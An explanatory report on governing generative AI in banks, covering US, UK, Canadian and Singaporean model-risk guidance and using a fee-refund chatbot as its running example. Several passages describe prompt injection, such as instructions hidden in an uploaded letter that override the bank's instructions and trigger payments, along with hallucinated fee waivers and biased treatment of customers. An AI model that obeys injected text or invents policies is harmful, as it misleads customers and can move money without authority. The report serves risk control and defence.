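# Governance controls for generative AI deployments: safeguards against hallucination, bias, prompt injection and data exposure

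## What model risk management covers and what language models change

Model risk management (MRM) is the practice of inventorying, testing, independently challenging and monitoring models to prevent harm from their errors or misuse. It comes from banking, where models help decide who gets a loan, what a hard-to-sell security is worth, and how much capital a bank should hold against possible losses. If a model is wrong, the bank can lend or trade on its output for months before anyone notices.

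In the United States, model risk management took its standard form in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) or agentic AI (systems that choose and carry out a series of actions through software tools). So a bank that wants its customers to use a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) has to work out for itself how much of the past fifteen years of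 practice in testing models still applies.

### The parts of the discipline

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output is a number. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused output. It arises either when the model contains an error or when a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose, such as applying a credit score fitted to salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

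The guiding idea is "effective challenge", which means that informed people with no stake in the model examine it critically and can force changes. The agencies wrote in 2011 that this takes incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the incentive to object, and a skilled junior analyst whom nobody listens to lacks influence.

In practice, model risk management starts with an inventory of the models a bank uses, is building or has recently retired. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which is the 2011 text with small changes, describes this inventory most fully. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on use, the date of the last update, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validation.

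Developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. They document the design and the data, then test the model for accuracy and stability, including on extreme inputs and in unusual market conditions, to find out where it fails. The model then goes through validation, an independent check that it is soundly designed and performs as intended for its stated use. Validators first check whether research supports the method and whether the data resemble the bank's own customers. They also run sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes by a sensible amount. A large change in output suggests that the model is unstable.

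Then they compare the model's output with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. For example, value-at-risk forecasts the loss that a trading desk should exceed only rarely. If the model estimates the one-day-in-a-hundred loss at $10 million, the desk should lose more than that on two or three of 250 trading days. Twelve such days would be strong evidence against the model. Four in a single week would also be a bad sign, because clustered losses suggest that the model adjusts slowly to changes in the market.

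Checking continues once the model is in use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks reviewed each model at least once a year, compared it with alternatives, and tracked overrides, where staff ignored or changed its output. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. Under the governance arrangements, the board and senior managers set policy, each model has an owner who answers for it, control staff can restrict its use, and internal audit checks that the whole system operates as described.

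The same principles apply to models bought from vendors, with allowances. The bank asks the vendor for evidence of how it developed and tested the product and where the product performs poorly. Since the vendor may keep the code secret, the bank relies more on sensitivity analysis and on comparison with other models. It still has to validate its own use of the product against its own outcomes, and it needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business.

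### The revision of April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of this in looser form. The agencies now ask banks to weigh a model's inherent risk (its complexity, assumptions and data) and its materiality (how much of the business depends on it and what it is used for). A model of little importance may only need to be listed and checked occasionally. The guidance no longer calls for an annual review. The agencies also put less weight on separating validators from developers, because they think quality depends more on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" than on reporting lines.

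The definition of a model is now narrower. It requires a "complex" quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. The agencies also dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories that make something a model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models. The 2011 letter had no such threshold, though the FDIC's version generally exempted banks with under $1 billion.

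The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote keeps their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that ignores the guidance could therefore still face action if its models cause large losses.

The definition of model risk also changed slightly, from "adverse consequences" in 2011 to "adverse financial consequences" in 2026. This change matters more for chatbots than for credit scores. When a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to dispute a charge, she bears the loss first. The bank may lose money later through complaints or a lawsuit, but a risk team that counts only the bank's own financial losses will be slow to notice the problem.

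Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because, the agencies wrote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Older machine learning, such as a classifier that flags suspicious card payments, remains in scope. For anything the guidance does not cover, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls.

Novelty is a slightly odd reason, because the 2011 text told banks what to do with a model too new to validate properly: write the gap down, tell senior management and add compensating controls. The better defence is that detailed guidance on a fast-moving technology would be out of date by the time it was published. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads the agencies in roughly this way and adds that banks must face the risks regardless. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators'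 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, focuses on how much bankers must now work out for themselves. It cites a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. Those gaps are a more useful warning than the growth in lawsuits, which looks more alarming than it is because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021.

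The old guidance also may not have fully covered chatbots, because its definition of a model required a quantitative output and a chatbot's answer about overdraft fees is text. A footnote in the 2011 guidance said only that more qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". However, a language model that scores complaint letters for severity from 1 to 10 does produce a number, so a bank could reasonably have treated it as a model under SR 11-7. The 2026 footnote excludes both uses, regardless of the form of the output.

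The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as "planned", and by early December there was no sign that the agencies had issued it. The proposed guidance on third-party risk is a separate consultation, and the agencies extended its comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

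By June, supervisors had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report carried in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, attorneys general pressed Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). A bank that treats the exclusion as permission to do nothing therefore risks being unprepared for questions examiners may already plan to ask.

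### Inside a language model application

A bank might want an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about accounts and fees. It pays a provider for access to a language model instead of training one, then sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. The bank builds everything else itself or buys it from a software vendor. The result is a language model application, which consists of a large language model and its instructions, retrieved documents, filters, tools and users.

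Suppose a customer asks why the bank charged her $35 and whether she can have it back. Her message first goes through a guardrail, a check outside the model that blocks, changes or flags an input, an output or an action. The software then searches the bank's policy documents for the passages closest to her question and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. It also adds the bank's standing instructions (answer only from these passages, stay polite, give no investment advice) and the conversation so far. The model receives all of this as one long text.

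The model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, the software draws one, and this repeats until the reply is complete. A second guardrail checks the reply before the customer reads it.

Some months later, the bank lets the assistant refund fees. This is a small technical change that lets the model write a short structured request naming an account and an amount, which the bank's software carries out. If the assistant also looks up the account, decides whether the customer qualifies and issues the refund, it is an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. The bank can keep a human in the loop, meaning an employee approves each refund before the money moves, or on the loop, meaning an employee watches as refunds go through and can intervene.

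Listing the whole application in the model inventory is clearly better than listing only the language model, because the bank's validators then test what the customer actually uses. If the inventory lists only the language model, they will spend their time on the one component whose inner workings they cannot inspect, and they may never test the search step, the instructions or the refund tool. Listing the whole application also causes the first trouble with the older assumptions, because a new paragraph in the fee schedule then counts as a change to the model.

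### The assumptions that come under strain

MRM assumes that a model has a defined use. A bank builds a mortgage default model, for example, only to predict mortgage defaults. But customers will ask the fee assistant about bereavement, tax, rival banks and their neighbours' accounts. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots". A bank can define a narrow purpose for the assistant, but the underlying model will attempt nearly any task, and the instructions that restrict it are only text that it usually follows. The 2011 guidance treats use outside the intended environment as a source of model risk, and customers use chatbots in this way every day.

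A language model's answers are also harder to test against outcomes because they are text rather than numbers. If a default model gives a group of borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank can check that estimate a year later by counting the defaults. No later event shows whether the assistant explained the overdraft policy correctly, so somebody has to compare the answer with the policy. Even if every sentence is accurate, the answer may omit the one exception that applied to this customer. The bank can turn these judgements into a score, such as the share of answers that the documents fail to support, but the score is only as good as the person or program doing the judging, and that judge needs validating too. The 2011 text allows expert judgement in outcomes analysis, so the method still applies, though it is harder to use.

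Results are also less repeatable because the software draws each word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness so that the software always picks the most likely word, but a hosted service may still vary slightly because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words ranks first. If an assistant gets a particular question wrong one time in twenty, a tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. A tester who asks it twenty times still has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing it, if each try is independent.

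Sensitivity analysis is also difficult because there is no good way to measure small changes in text. Adding the word "not" to a question should reverse the answer, while adding "please" should have no effect. Testers have to vary the meaning and the wording separately and decide in advance which answers should change.

The assumption of a known developer was already weak for purchased models. The agencies acknowledged in 2026 that a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methodology, but said the principles still apply. Banks have even less evidence about language models. A credit score vendor can say which borrowers it used and what the score is meant to predict. The provider of a general-purpose model trained it on a vast body of text with no particular bank in mind, so a bank can hardly determine whether the data represent its customers. The bank may also get the model through a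 software vendor that adds its own instructions and filters, which the bank has not read.

The 2026 text, which the Federal Reserve also reproduces as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ends by advising banks that customise a vendor's model to document, justify and evaluate their adjustments. In the fee assistant, these adjustments are nearly everything the bank can control, so the advice would matter a great deal if it applied.

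Finally, MRM assumes that the model version stays fixed. The FDIC text calls for change control, under which only approved people alter the code, the bank logs every change, and material changes go back to the validators. The provider of a hosted model, however, may retire a version on its own schedule. A bank can often keep a particular version for a while, but rarely for as long as it would keep a mortgage model. The bank changes its own parts of the application even more often. If staff correct the fee schedule, for example, the assistant may answer differently although nobody has changed the model. Fully validating the application after every such edit is impractical, but skipping validation altogether is reckless, so the bank needs a rule for which edits trigger which tests. SR 11-7 provides the principle of materiality but leaves the bank to set that rule.

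The refund tool raises a more fundamental problem than these five. MRM deals with decisions that people or fixed rules make with a model's help. Even in automated lending, a rule the bank wrote turns the model's score into one of a few outcomes, such as approve or decline. Once the assistant can pay refunds, the model's output is itself the decision. The OCC (2026) acknowledged the importance of this in a November framework for its examiners, noting that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text.

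Developers under the 2011 guidance test for extreme inputs and stressed markets, but people also try to manipulate financial models for money. Although fraud models have always had such opponents, a fraudster can usually change only the details of a transaction, while a customer can write anything to the assistant.

### Four risks and three views

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the sources it is meant to rely on. A bank's assistant might tell a customer, in the same tone as a correct answer, that the bank waives overdraft fees after a death in the family, even though no policy document contains such a rule.

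Bias here means that the application systematically treats people from different groups differently without a good reason. The assistant might readily mention refunds to customers who write fluent, confident English and send everyone else to a help page. A reviewer would have to compare conversations across groups to detect this, because no single conversation would reveal it.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it as a user (direct injection) or hide it in content that the model reads, such as an uploaded letter (indirect injection). If the assistant only answers questions, a successful attack mostly produces embarrassing text or leaks whatever the assistant can see. An attack can also move money once the assistant is able to refund fees.

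Third-party data exposure is the loss of control over data that passes to a model provider, a software vendor or their subcontractors. Customers tell the assistant their account numbers, and sometimes why they are short of money. This information is exposed even when the application works as designed, because the application sends it to another company.

There are three main views on what a bank should add to deal with these. One is that the bank can extend its existing risk management, because it already has the inventory, independent validators and vendor reviews, and needs new tests more than a new system. Another is that generative AI needs its own controls, because too many of the old tests work only when the output is a number that somebody can check against events. The third is that the bank should first limit the system's access and authority, based on the principle of least privilege,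 which means giving a system only the data access and powers that its task needs. For the fee assistant, the bank's own payment software could enforce a refund limit that no text the model reads or writes can raise.

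## The view that existing risk management can be extended

The argument for extending existing risk management begins with the law. A US lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant its reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a loan officer, a credit score or a language model made the decision. Stanley points out that the other rules on what banks do with AI output did not change when the agencies left generative AI out of their April guidance. Banks already employ people to apply those rules, and these people would have to examine the fee assistant in any case.

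Output from a language model also reaches other parts of the bank. Stanley writes that auditors already trace data from generative AI tools through credit models and into the reserves banks hold against expected loan losses. Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise a company's accounts and the summary omits a debt. The credit model then rates the company too highly, and the bank sets aside too little money. If one team reviewed the summary under AI rules while another reviewed the credit model under MRM, each could approve its part and miss the error.

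Validators' habits of effective challenge also carry over well because they do not require a numerical output. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, similarly argues that supervisors already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

Supporters of extending existing risk management finally argue that a separate AI regime would duplicate work and delay useful systems. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), and several called the UK's existing model risk guidance pragmatic. Regulated firms rarely ask for more regulation, so this is weak evidence. Participants also said their second-line risk functions (the staff who check the business, including validators) were cautious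 about AI, which may hold up deployment. American Banker blames rigid use of SR 11-7 for slowing the deployment of language models. The existing system can therefore cause delay too, so the argument works only if banks adapt that system.

Delays in deploying AI reduce safety as well as convenience. Stanley gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities at machine speed. Attackers are probably using similar tools, so a bank is worse protected if a validation process designed for loan-loss models prevents it from deploying AI for defence.

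### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, applies this view to bank supervision. It introduces a framework that examiners can use to evaluate banks' AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", however capable the system is.

The OCC wrote that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category and that banks need not define a separate risk appetite (a statement of how much risk the board will accept) for it. AI adds to or alters the risks that a bank already tracks. For example, the bank has a compliance problem if the fee assistant misstates a customer's rights and an operational problem if it pays the same refund twice.

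The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", roughly how far the system acts in place of a person. The technology's sophistication matters less. The OCC also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that could affect the classification, such as whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and what permissions the system has.

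By these standards, the fee assistant would probably move up a tier when it gained the refund tool, even though the language model would be the same. The bank can usually correct a wrong answer about a fee with a second message, but it may struggle to recover a refund that the customer has already spent.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

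| Pillar | Components | Example of what a bank may do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Document what the system may do, who may use it and which data it can reach |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | Assess each use before deployment and after material changes |
| Control | Cybersecurity; privacy; legal compliance; data governance; model risk management; human oversight (in or on the loop) | Treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit |
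| Oversight | Human oversight (in or on the loop); governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Test how to suspend the system and continue without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Match the rigour and independence of testing to the importance of the use |

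The component on model risk management partly reverses the April exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC considers some model risk management principles instructive for these systems, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. This can depend on how fast the system changes, how much its output varies and whether a vendor keeps updating the model. For the fee assistant, the bank might run a short automated test after every edit to the fee schedule and save full validation for a new model version or a new tool. The data governance component also covers data that the application creates, such as logs. The fee assistant's logs would include months of conversations about overdrafts, which are sensitive data that the bank did not have before.

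The OCC's framework does not bind banks, and almost all of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and examiners should adjust their work to the materiality of each use and, at community banks, to the bank's size and complexity.

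Banks will probably read it closely anyway. The OCC's regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, forbid examiners to criticise a bank for not complying with supervisory guidance, but let them cite guidance as an example of safe and sound conduct. SR 11-7 was also only guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to American Banker. The more serious weakness is that a list of things a bank may do doesn't define how much is enough.

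### How validators adapt their tests

The OCC leaves the details of testing to banks. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025) work out many of these details in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*. The seven authors work at Wells Fargo, though the paper does not necessarily represent the bank's views. They keep the three parts of validation in SR 11-7: conceptual soundness (whether the design makes sense), outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

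The process starts with a risk rating for the intended use. This rating depends on how much the business relies on the output, the consequences of errors, the complexity of the model and whether the bank can feasibly implement the required controls. The rating determines the minimum amount of testing.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators carry out six reviews:

1. They read the research on the chosen language model, because its provider may disclose little about how it was built.
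2. They check the quality of the data. Pattern-matching software can find card numbers, Social Security numbers and email addresses that should not be there. The test questions should also represent what customers ask, so validators can group questions by meaning and sample from each group. Otherwise a thousand routine questions about overdrafts would crowd out a dozen about bereavement.
3. They ask developers to justify the standing instructions and the settings that control randomness.
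4. They try to trace each fact in an answer to its source, since nobody can yet explain the model's behaviour as a whole.
5. They test for bias.
6. They compare the application with alternatives, including simpler ones. For the fee assistant, this could be a search box that displays the relevant paragraph of the fee schedule. If customers do just as well with the search box, the bank has no good reason to generate text.

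Outcomes analysis consists of five more reviews, the first of which covers performance. For an application that uses retrieval, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend three scores. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved passages support. If the assistant makes five statements about the customer's $35 fee and the passages support four, faithfulness is 80%. Answer relevance measures how completely and concisely the reply addresses the question, and context relevance measures whether the search found the right passages. Separate scores are useful because high faithfulness with low context relevance means that the assistant is accurately repeating the wrong document.

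Paying people to grade thousands of answers is too expensive, so a second language model can do most of the grading. Validators then have people grade a sample of the same answers to estimate how often the grading model is wrong.

In the second review, validators test robustness by adding misspellings, swapping in synonyms or reordering the retrieved passages, none of which should change the meaning of the answer. In the third, they look for weak spots by scoring each group of questions separately, because the average score can be good even when the answers on one subject are terrible.

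The fourth review checks for hallucination, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated ways to do this. A classifier can compare each part of an answer with the source text and score how strongly the two contradict each other. The model can answer the same question several times, and disagreement between the answers is treated as a warning sign. Or a language model can turn the key facts in an answer into questions, answer them separately and check whether the results match.

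These methods can miss invented answers. If the assistant invents a bereavement waiver and the policy documents never mention bereavement, the waiver may not contradict them, so a contradiction score could miss it. If the model invents the same waiver every time, the repeated answers will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The human-graded sample, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider always necessary, is therefore very important.

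The fifth review uses similar classifiers to find toxic language. Before launch, validators also check that the application behaves the same way in the live system as it did in development, and that the required controls are in place. These include limits on who can use the application and for what, and filters on inputs and outputs. After launch, the bank monitors measures such as user feedback and the share of attempted answers that succeed. It has thresholds for these measures and a plan for what to do when performance drops.

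Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no results from using this process, so their work does not show how many faults it catches or what it costs. It does establish that most of the old procedure has a workable equivalent for text. The largest exception is the language model's training data, which they call virtually impossible to test.

### Regulators that keep AI inside model risk rules

US regulators excluded generative AI from SR 26-2, but British and Canadian regulators have kept AI within their model risk guidance.

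In the UK, *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigants such as restrictions on use. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The PRA's *PS6/23* explains that the scope was narrowed because the PRA had not finished defining its simpler regime for smaller firms. It also reminds firms of every size to manage the risks of their models. A small British bank with a chatbot therefore has a general duty to manage model risk but doesn't have to follow the five principles.

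SS1/23 remains in force with small changes. In April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that meeting the principles is not a condition of internal model approval, and gave newly approved firms 12 months to comply. The Bank of England's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026), a letter to ministers that month, says that the principles are technology-neutral but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. The Bank said it intended to build on them during 2026 and was reviewing whether AI needed further guardrails. The PRA (2025) had already met 21 firms to discuss how the principles apply to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has taken a similarly practical approach, giving examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026).

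The British approach is expensive, however. Firms at an October 2025 roundtable reported significant increases in headcount, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025). They also disagreed about whether agents or systems with qualitative output count as models, and noted that teams have an incentive to choose whichever classification reduces their workload. Some teams will call an assistant a "tool" if that lets them avoid validation.

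Canada has mostly closed that loophole. Its banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a revised *Guideline E-23* in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. According to the Canadian law firm DWW, the previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, whereas the new one covers anything that "processes input data to generate results". The fee assistant clearly does that. The guideline also applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Such a broad definition could fill the inventory with trivial entries, so institutions may exempt models with negligible risk if they approve and track the exemptions.

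OSFI's guideline also addresses several assumptions that fit language models poorly. The risk rating can reflect a model's autonomy and its effect on customers. Changes to an algorithm, supporting components or data sources should prompt a review, and institutions should monitor outside dependencies such as version updates. A new fee schedule could therefore trigger a review, whose depth would depend on the risk rating. Like the US agencies, OSFI has the weakness of defining model risk as adverse financial impact, although it includes reputational consequences. The guideline is not yet in force, so nobody knows whether firms have the resources to apply it to hundreds of AI applications.

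### Failures outside the model

The main objection to extending model risk management is that it tests models, while many failures of a language model application start outside the model. Even if the model works as designed, the search step might retrieve last year's fee schedule, or a mistake in the bank's permissions might let the assistant open another customer's account.

Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. They thought risk managers should spend less effort on how a model turns inputs into outputs and more on testing, monitoring and guardrails for the whole system. Stanley reports that practitioners consider full validation before deployment nearly impossible because vendors keep updating their models and users keep finding new uses for them.

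Supporters of extension can reply that banks should validate the whole application and treat approval as provisional. This works well for the outdated fee schedule, because a validator who scores context relevance should find the error before launch, and monitoring can find it later. When institutions deploy AI models that depend on many components and third parties, OSFI also asks them to keep those models reliable, so the wider scope is not a radical departure.

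The reply is less convincing for security. Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify cybersecurity and third-party risk as "non-model" risks, which other specialists assess. They oddly place tests for jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions) under data quality. An attack that begins in an uploaded letter and ends with a payment could pass through systems that four teams oversee, even if each team had done its job properly. Giving every use an accountable owner, as the OCC suggests, would help if the owner could inspect all those systems and switch the application off.

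Agents expose a further limit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues define human-in-the-loop control as keeping the model's output out of automated workflows and having an expert review it before anyone uses it for a decision. A bank that applied this control strictly could let the assistant draft refund decisions but not issue refunds by itself.

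## The view that generative AI needs its own set of controls

Supporters of a dedicated set of controls for generative AI start from failures that older models didn't have, such as prompt injection. A sentence hidden in a letter uploaded to a bank's fee assistant can override the bank's instructions. With a credit scorecard, an applicant can lie about her income and get a better score than she deserves, but nothing she writes on the form changes how the scorecard works. Validators could find the assistant's design sound and its answers accurate even if the bank had no protection against such an attack.

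Hallucination is also mostly new. A model that predicts loan defaults can overestimate a borrower's risk, but it can't generate a message offering a customer a fee waiver that doesn't exist. The argument for separate controls is weaker for bias and third-party data exposure, because lenders have compared approval rates across groups for decades and have long sent customer data to outside processors. Banks need new tests for both, but they already have teams to run them.

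If a bank relies on general principles instead of a list of controls, each team has to guess what the principles require. Under a policy of testing every application for its limitations, the team behind the fee assistant might ask it fifty polite questions while the mortgage team asks its own chatbot five thousand, many of them hostile, and both would comply. The teams may also disagree on what counts as a hallucination. According to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, a partnership between the US Treasury and industry has produced an AI Lexicon to reduce such confusion between executives and the managers of risk, compliance and IT. The lexicon is also intended for bank examiners.

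An internal auditor also can't easily test whether oversight of the fee assistant was "appropriate", but she can check whether a second model reviewed every reply in March, who looked at the replies it flagged, and what they did about them. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes 230 control objectives for US banks, written with auditors in mind and developed with more than 100 financial institutions. Many specify how a system should behave, who is responsible and what records should be kept for an audit.

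The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Even so, it included a table of AI-specific risks for the components of its framework, with illustrative controls, which suggests that examiners needed more than the existing categories.

### The Singapore handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) is one of the most detailed public lists of controls for generative AI. Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, wrote it with the consultancy Accenture and the support of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. They drew on more than thirty uses of generative AI in their own organisations. The cover is dated May 2025, but the association published the handbook on 24 March 2026, according to *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a briefing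 by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

The banks identified fourteen risks and kept ten. Four of the ten are failures of the organisation: staff who don't know the risks, weak governance of models and their uses, too little human oversight, and no way for people to complain or seek redress when the output harms them. The other six concern the model:

- hallucination
- insufficient accuracy
- toxic output
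- biased output
- overconfidence, where the model presents uncertain or contradictory information so convincingly that users stop checking it
- degradation from unexpected use, where people use the model in ways that its developers didn't plan for and it fails unpredictably

The banks left out data leakage, weak control over third-party providers, rules on where models and data are located, and the lack of intellectual property protection for AI output. They recommended that the association's other committees, such as those on cybersecurity and third parties, address these. Prompt injection isn't among the fourteen risks. It appears only as a technique for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A bank that relied on the handbook alone would therefore have very few controls against data leakage and prompt injection, two of the fee assistant's four main risks. Bhattacharyya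 and colleagues left a similar gap when they assigned cybersecurity and vendors to other specialists.

The handbook has nine "guardrails", divided into 44 numbered controls. The association uses "guardrail" broadly, for training and policy as well as filters, so each of the nine is a family of controls. The table below shows where each guardrail would act in the fee assistant and which risks the banks mainly pair with it.

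| Family of controls | Where it acts | Main risks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Across the bank, outside the application | All ten | Keep an inventory of AI uses, with their purposes and data sources |
| Filtering and control | Before and after the model, and in its standing instructions | Hallucination, overconfidence, bias, toxic output | Use a second model to check replies before customers read them |
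| Customised model design | In the model and the retrieval step | All six model risks | Retrieve trusted documents, or train the model further on the bank's material |
| Red teaming | In a test environment, before launch and periodically afterwards | Unexpected use, toxic output | Build a set of hostile prompts and keep extending it |
| Prompt design | In the text sent to the model | Hallucination, bias, toxic output | Include examples of safe answers to harmful requests |
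| Monitoring and validation | At purchase, before launch and in live use | Hallucination, inaccuracy, degradation, toxic output | Score replies against a trusted source |
| Human-in-the-loop moderation | Before an output takes effect, or in later samples | Inadequate oversight, inaccurate or harmful output | Have experts approve high-risk outputs and record their decisions |
| User feedback | In the chat window, after a reply | Hallucination, overconfidence, lack of redress | Link to the source and let customers report errors |
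| User transparency and consent | In the chat window | Misplaced trust in the output | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI system |

The filters can be simple rules that search for particular phrases, models that score text for unwanted content, or a second language model that processes the input or output and selects an action. The association rates filters, prompts, feedback and disclosure as the easiest families to implement, and customised model design as the hardest. It puts retrieval in the hardest family, even though a bank can add retrieval without changing the model. A bank that took the ratings literally might postpone retrieval when it could build it fairly early.

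Banks don't have to apply every control to every use. They first rate the risk of each use, then choose controls based on that rating, how much the system deals with customers, and how complex and predictable the technology is. In the association's example of document summaries, a tool that condenses internal memos might need only a few controls. If staff use the summaries to check a customer's identity and background, the bank might require a person to confirm every extracted fact. Testers would also check whether the summary changes when the user hints at the answer they want.

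The fee assistant crosses a similar line when it goes from directing customers to forms to approving reimbursements. The association suggests that periodic human checks may be enough for the first task, but that the second may need comprehensive human monitoring. It also says that if a bank can't afford to implement a use responsibly, the use "should not be implemented at all".

Coding assistants are harder to classify because developers use the same product for minor suggestions and for critical software. The association suggests applying some controls to all users and adding restrictions for high-risk work. The same approach would suit a general office assistant, because a bank could never list everything the assistant might be used for.

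The handbook has two weaknesses apart from the missing risks. The association treats "system context and design" as mainly the responsibility of the companies that develop the underlying models, and concentrates on later stages. But the bank decides which documents the fee assistant searches, which accounts it can access and whether it can pay refunds, and these decisions largely determine how much harm a failure can do.

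Many of the controls are also loosely worded. For example, red teamers need a "sufficiently large" set of hostile prompts. Most of the controls have no named owner or pass mark. The Association of Banks in Singapore has since produced a companion guide to help firms assess whether their controls work, according to its *AI & Data Management* page.

In the handbook, the association tells banks to combine the new inventory and risk assessments with their existing ones where feasible, and to consider giving model risk teams the tools and expertise to do the work. This suggests that the dedicated controls are additions to existing model risk management, and that the disagreement with the extension view is mostly about how much the bank should specify in advance.

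### Other lists and their dates

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fills the handbook's largest gaps. NIST published the final version in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI risk framework, according to Redoubt Forge's online compliance guide, *NIST AI 600-1*. The profile covers twelve risks, including confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), harmful bias, data privacy, information security, and problems in third-party components. Prompt injection comes under information security, so the profile covers all four of the fee assistant's main risks.

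NIST wrote the profile for model developers as well as organisations that deploy models, so it includes risks that the fee assistant's team can largely ignore, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation sets its policies, works out how and where it will use the system, tests it, and then deals with the problems it finds. NIST labels each action with the risks it addresses, which makes the list easy to search. The profile is voluntary, and a bank that uses it still has to choose the actions, assign owners and set limits.

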